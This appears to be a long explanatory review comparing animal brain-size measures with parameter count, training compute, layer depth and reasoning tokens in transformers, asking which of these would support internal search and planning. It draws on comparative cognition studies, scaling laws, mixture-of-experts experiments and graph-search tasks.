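# Parameter count, training compute, depth and inference-time computation as AI analogues of brain size

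## Brain size and what its counterpart in a neural network would have to measure

Biologists have long looked to brain size to explain why some animals behave more flexibly than others. Larger artificial neural networks generally do better on tests, so people ask what in a network corresponds to brain size. The usual answer is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Other candidates are the amount of computation used in training, the number of steps a network can take in sequence, the number of times it reuses the same steps, and the amount of text it writes for itself before it answers. A network can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

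The choice among these analogues matters most for the ability to search through possible actions, which means working out where several of them would lead and choosing on that basis. Some arguments in AI safety rest on the assumption that larger networks, like larger brains, are more likely to search for ways of reaching a goal. Whether this is true depends partly on what a larger brain gives an animal, and biologists disagree about that.

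### What brain size predicts in animals

Biologists mainly use three measures of brain size. The simplest is the brain's volume or mass. The second, relative brain size, corrects for body size, usually through the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body weight. The third is the number of neurons, either in the whole brain or in a region such as the cerebral cortex of mammals or the pallium, the comparable part of a bird's forebrain.

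Much of the case for using absolute brain volume comes from an experiment by MacLean and colleagues (2014) on 567 animals of 36 species. Beran (2015) describes its two tasks in *The comparative science of "self-control"*. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it, and failed if it still searched the old place. In the other, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then met a transparent one, and failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall. Absolute brain volume predicted success better than any other measure the team tried. Beran praised the scale of the data but denied that they revealed much about the evolution of self-control. His doubt is fair, given a distinction that Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) draw in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*.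 They separate self-control proper, which means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, from motor self-regulation, which means only holding back a movement. The cylinder task measures motor self-regulation. Neither task requires an animal to work out a sequence of moves.

The correlation also differs between groups of animals. A reanalysis of the moved-food task in *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) found that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance. The paper also cites MacLean and colleagues' own finding that success correlated with brain size among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not among other mammals (p = 0.71). *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* points out that MacLean and colleagues tested very few birds. In a cylinder-task study by Kabadayi's team, summarised by Chappell (2016) in *Bird brains*, larger-brained birds did better than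 smaller-brained birds, but birds as a group did as well as primates with far larger brains.

Robert Deaner's group used a broader measure of ability, but only for primates. *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others* (2006) pooled published studies from nine kinds of experiment and estimated an overall score for each genus. Some genera did better across the range of tests, and none excelled only at particular kinds. A year later the group compared eight measures of brain size as predictors of that score. According to *Bigger Is Smarter!*, Grand Valley State University's release on the study, whole-brain size and neocortex size both predicted the score well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not.

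Deaner warned against taking this too literally, because the sample had too few species to settle the matter and elephants and whales have larger brains than humans. *Whatever you want* also notes that body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size between primates. A measure of absolute brain size is therefore nearly a measure of body size too, and of anything that goes with a large body, such as a long life in which to learn. The best measure may be one that partially corrects for body size. *A farewell to EQ* (2021) estimates from males and females of the same species that the brain needed to run a larger body grows only as about the 0.27 power of body mass, a much gentler slope than comparisons across all mammals usually give. It finds that a measure built on this slope fits the cognitive studies better than EQ does.

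Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, dissolved the brain of one adult male African elephant into a uniform suspension and counted the cells. The brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average of 86 billion, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex had twice the mass of a human cortex but only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in the human cortex. This fits the view that the number of cortical neurons is what matters. It fits less well with Herculano-Houzel's own earlier proposal, which added the neurons of the cortex and cerebellum together, because the elephant's total is much higher than ours.

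*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) applies the same method to birds and reports that parrot and songbird brains contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. The team dissected 28 species, according to *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016). Large parrots and members of the crow family have at least as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much larger brains. For a single measure from the animal literature, the number of neurons in the cortex or pallium would be a better choice than brain volume.

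It would still be only a correlation, and a correlation across species does not show which property of the brain is responsible, because large brains differ from small ones in many ways at once. Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are Bigger Brains Better?*, argue that part of the extra size reflects the larger neurons that large bodies need, and that much of the rest consists of more copies of the same circuits. These copies allow sharper senses, more parallel processing and more storage. Chittka and Niven doubt that they produce new kinds of behaviour, which they think may depend more on modularity and the pattern of connections. In Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, Chittka compares large brains to larger hard drives rather than better processors. The usual example of a capable small brain is the honeybee's, which supports navigation, learning and categorisation in about a cubic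 millimetre, with almost a million neurons according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*.

Size is relevant even there, as *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* reports in its title, but nobody has isolated the cause. Farnworth and Montgomery (2024), in *Evolution of neural circuitry and cognition*, list three ways a circuit can evolve (replication of its cells, rewiring, and changes in how existing cells behave) and write that it remains largely unclear which of them affect performance. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* says that more neurons might well let a person remember more facts, but asks how another 50 billion would help someone complete an unfamiliar pattern on an IQ test in a minute.

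### How a transformer computes

The candidate properties can be separated in artificial networks because engineers set them individually. Nearly all large language models are transformers, so comparing them with brains requires a rough understanding of how transformers work.

A program first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the lists at all positions at once, mainly through attention. For each position, the layer computes how relevant the other positions are, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to that position's list. In most language models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A layer usually has several attention heads, which work in parallel with different weightings, followed by a small network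 that processes each position separately.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, write a simplified version, without that small network, in one line:

$$X^{(l+1)} = X^{(l)} + \sigma\left(\mathrm{Atten}^{(l)}(X^{(l)})\right)$$

Here $X^{(l)}$ is the whole table of numbers that enters layer $l$, $\mathrm{Atten}^{(l)}$ is that layer's attention, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Layer $l+1$ cannot begin until layer $l$ has finished, because it works on layer $l$'s output. But within a layer, thousands of operations run at once. A network's width is the amount it computes in parallel within a layer.

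After the last layer, the network turns the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one. Each run, from input to next token, is called a forward pass. In a standard transformer, information moves through the layers once per pass and never loops back, whereas the brain has many feedback loops.

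The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how relevant one position is to another, what passes between them and how each layer transforms it. They start at random values. Training compares the network's predictions of the next token with the real one across a great deal of text, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess-playing transformer with about 270 million parameters, a list of 1,024 numbers at each position, and 16 layers, so it performs all its multiplications in 16 successive rounds.

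### Five measures and three meanings of size

Parameter count is the number of weights in the network. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights, so it has fewer active parameters than total parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Recurrent iterations are repeated uses of the same layers on the network's own internal state, as in a looped transformer, which runs a block of layers several times before it outputs a token. Reasoning tokens are intermediate text that a model generates before its answer, with a forward pass for each token.

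Serial depth needs refining because a model that writes a long chain of reasoning also performs a long chain of dependent steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore distinguishes opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps that passes through no readable text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that for a standard transformer this is proportional to the number of layers, if the written reasoning counts as readable and the internal numbers as unreadable.

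People can mean three different things when they call a mind or a machine big: that it stores a lot, that it can run many dependent steps before it acts, or that a lot of evolution and learning (for an animal) or training (for a network) went into shaping it. Parameter count mainly measures storage, and training compute measures shaping. Serial depth, recurrent iterations and reasoning tokens all affect the number of steps.

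In animals, storage capacity, learning time and the number of dependent processing steps are hard to separate. A species with a large brain has more room for memories and also tends to live longer, so it has more time to learn. Deaner's co-author Carel van Schaik offered long life as one reason why larger species might gain more from intelligence. Neither brain volume nor neuron count measures how many dependent steps an animal's brain completes before the animal moves. The replicated circuits that Chittka and Niven describe would add storage and parallel work without adding dependent steps. So even the best animal evidence cannot show which of the three to look for in a network. An engineer can vary them separately in a transformer by widening its layers without adding any, adding layers while narrowing each one to keep the parameter count the same, or training an unchanged design for longer.

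### A small graph that requires looking ahead

Search is easiest to study on a directed graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by one-way arrows. Take this one:

```
      A → B → C → G   (goal)
    ↗
  S
    ↘
      W → X → Y → Z   (dead end)
```

A traveller at S wants to reach G, and the only choice is whether to go first to A or to W. The answer is obvious in the drawing, but a network receives the arrows as a list in random order, such as X→Y, C→G, S→W, A→B, Y→Z, S→A, W→X, B→C. The arrows leaving S don't show which choice is right, because the two branches look alike for three moves and differ only at the fourth, where the branch through A reaches G and the branch through W reaches Z.

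This is a small instance of the task that *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) gave to transformers. Given a list of arrows, a start and a goal, the model must output the next vertex on a path to the goal. The task also models logical proof. If we read each arrow as an "if … then" statement, a path from S to G is a proof of G from S, and choosing A is choosing the first step of the proof.

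Look-ahead is the number of future steps that one must consider to choose the present step correctly. Saparov and colleagues define it as

$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}$$

where $|P|$ is the number of steps on the path from start to goal and each $|S_i|$ is the length of a path that leaves the start in some other direction. The minimum is there because one can settle the question in two ways: follow the right path until it reaches the goal, or follow every wrong path until it gives out. Here both take four steps, so the look-ahead is 4. If the lower branch stopped at W, then $|S_1|$ would be 1 and so would the look-ahead, since a single step would rule that branch out and leave only A.

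A network performs internal search on this graph if it traces within its activations where A and W lead, and outputs A because that branch reaches G. It need not trace the branches one after the other, but it must represent the alternatives and their outcomes internally, and the outcomes must decide the choice. A model that writes "W, X, Y, Z", finds no way on, returns to S and tries A is also searching, but in text. Ma and Sojoudi study this procedure, depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end and backs up on failure. Writing out the search does not always remove the need for internal search. Saparov and colleagues observe that the first vertex a model writes is already a choice, so to be sure of avoiding a wrong turn, the model would have to complete the search before writing anything.

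A network can also find the right answer without searching, by using learned patterns that reproduce the results of search. This is called amortised planning, and the searching is done beforehand, to produce the training data. Ruoss and colleagues had the chess engine Stockfish, which does search, evaluate about 15 billion pairs of positions and moves, and trained transformers to predict its evaluations. To play, a program uses the network to estimate the value of each legal move and picks the highest. No part of the program looks further ahead than that, yet the largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it had not memorised them. Stockfish, at the setting used to produce the data, solved 99.8%.

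Good play therefore does not prove that a network searches. The network might still search without a search program around it, because its learned patterns might include some tracing of moves inside the 16 layers. One can probe for this on the example graph by replacing C→G with C→Z and Y→Z with Y→G, which changes the correct first move from A to W but leaves everything within three steps of S the same. A network that traces the branches will switch to W, while one that has learned to associate the look of such a map with A will not, unless its training covered enough altered maps for its patterns to register the change. With enough training of that kind, behaviour alone may no longer distinguish the two.

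Latent planning is a looser notion than internal search. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the term when a model's internal representation of a future word or idea both causes the model to produce it later and shapes the text before it. For example, a model may write "an" rather than "a" because it already represents "accountant". This is a kind of planning without written reasoning, but the definition does not require the model to have represented "baker" as an alternative and compared where the two would lead.

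## Parameter count: how much a network can store

People who treat parameter count as the counterpart of brain size usually match one parameter to one synapse, the junction through which one neuron influences another. Training changes how strongly one number inside a network affects another, just as experience changes how strongly a synapse passes on a signal. Under this analogy, a network's parameter count would correspond to the number of synapses in a brain.

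The human neocortex has on the order of 140 trillion synapses. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, or one for every 800 of those synapses. A model with a trillion parameters would still have only one for every 140. A honeybee has roughly 140,000 neurons in its mushroom bodies, the structures that biologists compare to a mammal's cortex. If each has 7,000 synapses, a figure borrowed from human brains, the total is about a billion. By this estimate, GPT-3 had as many connections as 175 bees or one hedgehog. GPT-3 could write essays and a hedgehog can forage, but neither could do the other's task, so the matching totals predict little about what either can do.

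### Where the synapse analogy fails

Parameters are most like synapses in their precision. Neuroscientists can recover about five bits of information from the strength of a synapse, and engineers can usually compress a parameter to eight bits, sometimes four, without much loss of performance.

The analogy between parameters and synapses is weaker on timing. A synapse can act many times a second, and the brain's feedback loops let the same synapses contribute repeatedly to one decision, whereas each parameter in a standard transformer contributes at only one stage of the forward pass.

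A transformer applies the same parameters at every position in the text. A brain cannot copy the strength of one synapse to another, so it needs separate connections to do the same job in different parts of the visual field. In this respect, one parameter may perform the function of many synapses. But in a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters are unused for any given token.

Neurons and artificial units differ too. An artificial unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. The branches of a cortical neuron combine their inputs in more complicated ways before the signal reaches the cell body, so imitating one neuron may take many artificial units in several layers. Some of these differences make a parameter worth more than a synapse and others make it worth less, so equating one parameter with one synapse could be wrong by orders of magnitude in either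 direction.

The analogy between synapses and parameters is still useful because learning makes lasting changes to both. This suggests that parameter count limits how much a network can store.

### Two bits per parameter

A counting argument makes the limit precise. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, apply it to a network that must memorise $n$ arbitrary yes-or-no answers. If the network has $W$ parameters and each takes $c$ bits, there are at most $2^{cW}$ different settings of the parameters. But there are $2^n$ possible lists of answers, so the network can reproduce any list it might meet only if

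$$2^{cW} \ge 2^n, \quad\text{that is,}\quad W \ge n/c.$$

No arrangement of layers can get around this. The bound also has no term for the number of steps a network takes.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how close real networks come to the limit. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. A network cannot guess such facts from general knowledge, so correct answers must come from its parameters. The random choices also make the information easy to measure in bits. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities, for instance, contains about 16 bits, and all of one person's details contain about 48.

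After enough training, the networks stored about two bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. At that rate, a network with 100 million parameters can hold the details of about four million people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that seven billion parameters could store more than all of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Rounding each parameter to eight bits did not reduce storage, but rounding to four bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits, from work that separated memorisation from generalisation, and takes two to four bits as the plausible range.

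Many networks will store less than the maximum of two bits per parameter. Networks reached that figure when training presented each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 presentations, they stored about one bit per parameter. For networks that saw each useful fact 100 times, filling seven-eighths of the training text with useless material reduced storage of the useful material by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages, much as a web address identifies a reliable site, cut that loss to a factor of two.

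The graph from the first section shows why storage is a poor substitute for search. Its nine vertices could be labelled with any of 26 letters, which gives more than a trillion versions of the same graph. A network that memorised the right branch for each version, using one bit per version, would need over 500 billion parameters at two bits per parameter. A network that follows the arrows needs no stored answers, only enough steps to reach the end of a branch.

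### Why lower loss need not mean better planning

Storage would matter less to the comparison with brain size if parameter count also predicted everything else a network can do. An influential early result seemed to point that way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, which is the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. When neither data nor training time held the networks back, loss followed

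$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and positions. Doubling $N$ lowers the loss by about 5%.

The shape of the network seemed to matter much less. For a standard transformer, $N \approx 12\,n\,d^2$, where $n$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth 40-fold while holding $N$ fixed, and saw only small changes in loss. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 layers of width 1,600. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, clearly departed from the trend.

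Even so, 3% is a sizeable gap, since by their formula it takes about 50% more parameters to lower the loss by that much. Later work found larger effects of shape. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) reports that in one follow-up, depth had an unusually strong effect on how well models did at tasks after pretraining. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) finds that, of two models with 1.01 billion parameters each, the one with 36 layers consistently beats the wider one with 9.

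A more basic problem is that loss is an average over all tokens, and few tokens in ordinary text require planning. Suppose a model must write the path A, B, C, G. Only the first vertex requires it to look ahead, because after that it can copy each next step from the list of arrows. A model that cannot look ahead will give A and W a probability of one half each, so its loss on that token is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If one such choice comes up in every 1,024 tokens, the length of text that Kaplan and colleagues used, even a complete failure to plan raises the average loss by less than 0.001. By comparison, doubling the parameter count of a model with a billion parameters changes the loss by about 0.12.

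Allen-Zhu and Li similarly argue that a model can lower its average loss by improving on easy text while getting slightly worse on hard text. Researchers therefore have to test planning directly, and tests comparing deep and wide networks have produced conflicting results. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) arranges 100,000 parameters in configurations ranging from one wide layer to ten narrow ones, and finds similar accuracy on graph problems throughout. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tests 54 transformers trained on written-out searches for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On depth-first searches, doubling the width at a fixed depth changed the best accuracy by less than one percentage point. Deep models were as much as 11 points more accurate than wide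 ones with one method of encoding token positions, but less than one point more accurate with another.

Small problems may fit within one or two layers. For problems that grow with the length of the input, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) argues that a network would need an impractical amount of width to make up for lacking a little extra depth.

### Total and active parameters

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Adding parameters therefore increases both storage and computation, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps. Mixture-of-experts models separate them. In each layer, several small networks called experts replace the usual one. A router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few that score highest, and adds up their weighted outputs. Mixtral, for example, has 47 billion parameters in total but uses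 only about 12 billion for each token.

If brain size corresponds to storage, a network's total parameter count should matter, and for recall it does. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as a model with 32 experts, which used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

Jelassi and colleagues compared recall with a task closer to search by training dense and mixture-of-experts transformers, all with 12 layers, on two artificial problems. In the first, a model memorised a phone book of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, and its capacity was the size of the largest book it could recall with at least 90% accuracy. Capacity increased with total parameters, and one mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. In the second, a model saw the edges of a new 50-vertex graph and had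 to write a shortest path between two of its vertices. Adding experts helped little on this task, where accuracy increased with active parameters.

The paper includes a proof, for a single-layer transformer, of why experts might not help. To decide whether a two-step path joins two vertices, the transformer must use attention to combine information about many edges into one list of numbers. The experts work on that list only afterwards, so if it is too short to hold the information, no number of experts can recover what was lost. A dense network with a somewhat longer list can solve the problem.

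This is the most relevant mixture-of-experts result for internal search, but it does not show that active parameters are the right measure of it. Every model had 12 layers and sent each token to two experts, so the only way to add active parameters was to widen the network. The experiment therefore shows that width helped more than extra experts, but it did not test the effect of adding depth. Jelassi and colleagues also did not examine the models' internal computations to see whether those that found the paths were comparing alternatives.

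Evidence from ordinary language models is less clear. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, held training compute fixed and varied the share of inactive experts. Sparser models, which have more inactive experts, reached a lower loss, and the best of them had more total parameters but fewer active ones. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at five compute budgets. But Abnar and colleagues found that, at equal loss, sparser models did worse at reading comprehension, though not at language understanding, commonsense or world knowledge. They suspect that the sparser models did too little computation per token, and found that writing out reasoning helped these models more than dense ones. They warn that the result may reflect the small scale of their experiments.

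Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a sharper split between trivia and reasoning tasks. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts steadily lowered the loss and improved answers to trivia questions. It also improved scores on school mathematics problems up to a point, but then lowered them. Programming scores followed a similar pattern when the number of active parameters was large. Neither reinforcement learning nor a majority vote over 128 attempts at each problem removed the decline.

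More experts also meant less data for each parameter, because the amount of training text stayed the same. Mathematical accuracy peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter, counting all the parameters. This is also the best ratio for dense models under the Chinchilla law, a rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. Nakamura and colleagues accept that more training text might shift the best design towards more experts.

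*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) supports that reading. In its experiments, adding experts at equal training compute improved both reasoning and overall scores. Models with 0.3 billion active parameters and at least eight times the usual number of experts beat a dense model with a billion parameters on both. The smallest of these had 1.3 billion parameters in total. The training budget implies that it was trained on about 200 tokens for each of them, ten times the ratio at which accuracy peaked for Nakamura and colleagues, so extra parameters had plenty of data to absorb.

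Total parameters therefore help with both recall and reasoning when there is enough data to train them, but they help more reliably with recall. Active computation has a separate effect. Nakamura and colleagues found that sending each token to more experts improved performance in mathematics even at the same number of tokens per parameter. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) finds that Mixtral's ability to combine facts from a text fits its active parameter count better than its total, although a single model is weak evidence. All these benchmarks are also only indirect tests of internal search, because a model can answer a mathematics problem from a familiar pattern or work it out in writing.

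### A robot planner with a larger predictor

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, September 2026) tested more directly how parameter count affects planning, using networks that predict the results of a robot arm's actions. A vision network with fixed parameters turns camera images into lists of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, estimates how those numbers will change after a given action. A separate program, the planner, tries many sequences of actions in the predictor, scores each by how close it comes to an image of the goal, and improves the best of them. The search takes place outside the networks, so the parameters affect only the quality of the predictions.

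To measure how far ahead a predictor could guide action, the team took moments from successful demonstrations and compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. The predictor estimated the outcome of each sequence, and the program ranked the sequences by how close those outcomes came to the demonstration's scene a given number of steps later. The "plannable range" is the largest number of steps at which, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences outranked the expert's.

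The smallest predictor had 3.75 million parameters and a range of ten steps. The team trained five larger ones, the largest with 305.5 million parameters, 81 times as many as the smallest. The larger predictors made better predictions, but their range was still ten steps.

The experiment's design makes this weaker evidence against parameter count than it first appears. Every predictor imagined only five steps, so when the target was further away, the program had to judge actions by a sequence that stopped short of it. Even when the team replaced the predictor with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. A larger predictor could hardly have done better. When the imagined sequence did reach the target, every predictor scored almost perfectly against random alternatives, so that test could not separate them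 either.

The measurement was also coarse. The team tested distances of five, ten and twenty steps, so they would have missed an improvement from ten steps to fifteen. All the larger predictors also had more training data than the smallest, so size was not the only thing that changed. The extra data should have favoured the larger networks, which makes the lack of improvement more striking.

The team also gave the planner ten times as many candidate sequences to consider, each still five steps long. On three tasks that it had been failing, it succeeded in 0 of 60 attempts before the change and 0 of 60 after. Considering more sequences did not make up for looking only five steps ahead on those tasks, though it might still help on tasks where the planner sometimes succeeds.

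On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, imagining twenty steps ahead instead of five raised success from 17% to 37%. Success still reached 29% when the search used fewer candidates to keep total computation the same. The number of dependent steps mattered more here than the size of the network that computed each one, at least for a search run by an outside program.

### How stored knowledge can help a search

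The best argument for parameter count is that search and storage are partly interchangeable. A planner that can judge intermediate positions well does not have to follow every branch to its end. On the example graph, a traveller who already knows that B leads to the goal can stop searching after two steps. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues plays from learned judgements of moves, without a search program. An engine that does search also gains from better judgement of the positions where it stops.

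Stored knowledge can even free up layers in a network. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a mixture-of-experts model a large table for looking up the last few tokens of text. They removed some experts so that the new model matched the old one in total parameters and computation per token. At 27 billion parameters, the table raised scores on a test of general knowledge by 3.4 points and on a set of reasoning tasks by 5.0. The team suggests that an ordinary transformer spends several early layers recognising common names and phrases, while a lookup does this at once and leaves more layers for other work.

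The gain came from using the same number of parameters differently. The model did best when the table got 20–25% of the spare parameters. Giving the table nearly all of them made the model worse because, as Cheng and colleagues put it, "memory cannot replace computation". Larger language models show more signs of latent planning, but they usually have more layers and more training as well as more storage.

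The robot study gives some idea of how far stored knowledge can go. Alrasheed and colleagues had a separate network, which had learned to choose actions directly from images and instructions, propose eight sequences at each step for the predictor to compare. On sixteen mostly familiar tasks, with nearby intermediate goals, this succeeded 77% of the time. The planner alone succeeded 76% of the time with the same kind of goals, but considered 300 sequences at each step. The learned proposals cut the number of sequences to compare almost 40-fold without lowering the success rate, though running the second network also takes computation. On four variants that neither network had trained on, such as closing a tap instead of opening it, the eight proposals succeeded 49% of the time and the broader search 99%.

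## Training compute: how much was spent on finding the parameters

Parameter count limits how much a network can store, but training determines how close the network comes to that limit. Training compute, the number of operations used in training, depends on both the size of the network and the amount of data it learned from. It is a less natural candidate than parameter count for an analogue of brain size, because it is a property of the training process rather than of the network itself.

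### Six operations per parameter per token

Engineers usually estimate the training compute $C$ of a transformer as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. To process a token, the network multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Tracing the error back through the layers, to work out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ is the number of active parameters.

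Chinchilla, a language model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}.$$

An older model, Gopher, has 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ for Gopher, and Hoffmann and colleagues' more detailed count gives $5.76 \times 10^{23}$. Chinchilla used essentially the same amount of training compute, but on a smaller model and more data.

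### Dividing the budget between size and data

Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, although it had only a quarter as many parameters and was trained with about the same amount of compute. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Even with fewer parameters to store facts in, it recalled more of them, answering 31.5% of one set of trivia questions compared with Gopher's 24.5%.

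Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted this from more than 400 smaller training runs. They found that the loss roughly followed

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The first term, $E$, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a sentence can often continue in several ways. The second is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the runs. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term and adding text shrinks only the third, so if a developer uses nearly all the compute on one, the other soon limits how much further the loss can fall.

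If the two exponents are equal, parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, so four times the compute is best spent on twice as many parameters and twice as much text. All three of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimation methods gave results close to this. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that size should grow much faster than data, which is why developers built models like Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the earlier team's failure to adjust the training schedule to the length of each run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups have since confirmed near-equal growth, although better data lowers the ideal amount of text per parameter.

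The law also shows how far extra training can make up for a smaller network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses exponents of about 0.35 and an optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. With those figures, a developer who halves the size of a network trained at the optimal ratio needs 2.5 times as much text to reach the same loss, and so 25% more compute. Quartering the network takes about 16 times as much text and four times the compute. A network an eighth of the size cannot reach the same loss with any amount of text, because its small size alone adds more to the loss than limited size and limited text together added for the original network.

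Developers often spend more on training a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, while many later models were deliberately trained on far more than 20. Ranking models by parameter count would be misleading when these ratios differ so much.

Some people who compare brains with networks argue that training compute predicts ability much better than parameter count does. They point out that successful networks generally have many more parameters than their tasks need, so a small network trained for a long time can match a large one trained briefly. They see the human brain as a very large network trained for a short time.

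The evidence supports this as long as developers divide the compute well between parameters and training tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, which took almost 50% more compute than training Chinchilla. It still did worse than Chinchilla on three of the four common-sense tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues report scores for both models.

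Gopher beat Chinchilla on only eight of 119 tasks, and four of those involve step-by-step reasoning: college mathematics, formal logic, mathematical induction and logical arguments. Both models have 80 layers, but Gopher's are twice as wide, so it does more computation on each token. On such problems, extra computation per token may help more than extra data, though a few losses of this kind could easily be due to chance.

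### A large brain or a long education?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* estimates how much compute it might take to train a network that could transform the economy. Two of its reference points, or anchors, are based on how nature produced human intelligence.

The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while a child grows into an adult. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), which builds on Cotra's report, takes one second of brain activity to be worth between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations. A billion seconds, or about 32 years, would then be worth between $10^{22}$ and $10^{26}$ operations, with $10^{24}$ in the middle. Chinchilla's training used more than half of that middle figure. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by the nervous systems of all the animals that lived while human intelligence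 evolved, which Cotra put at around $10^{41}$ operations.

Neither anchor measures brain size. Cotra used the brain's computing power separately, to estimate how much computation a network should do each second when it runs. The lifetime anchor multiplies that power by the time spent learning, much as $6ND$ multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of text, and brain size corresponds to only one of the two factors.

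Someone who favours training compute as the analogue could reply that animals with larger brains usually spend longer learning. A correlation between brain size and flexible behaviour might therefore really be a correlation with brain size multiplied by learning time, and training compute would be the right counterpart to that product.

This is a reasonable account of the animal data, but training compute is still not a property of a network in the way that size is a property of a brain. Two networks with the same parameter values behave identically, even if one took ten times as much compute to train. Training compute can affect behaviour only through the parameters it produces, and a badly designed training run can waste most of it. Longer training also doesn't change the number of layers or the amount of arithmetic per token, so it gives the network no more steps in which to search during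 a forward pass.

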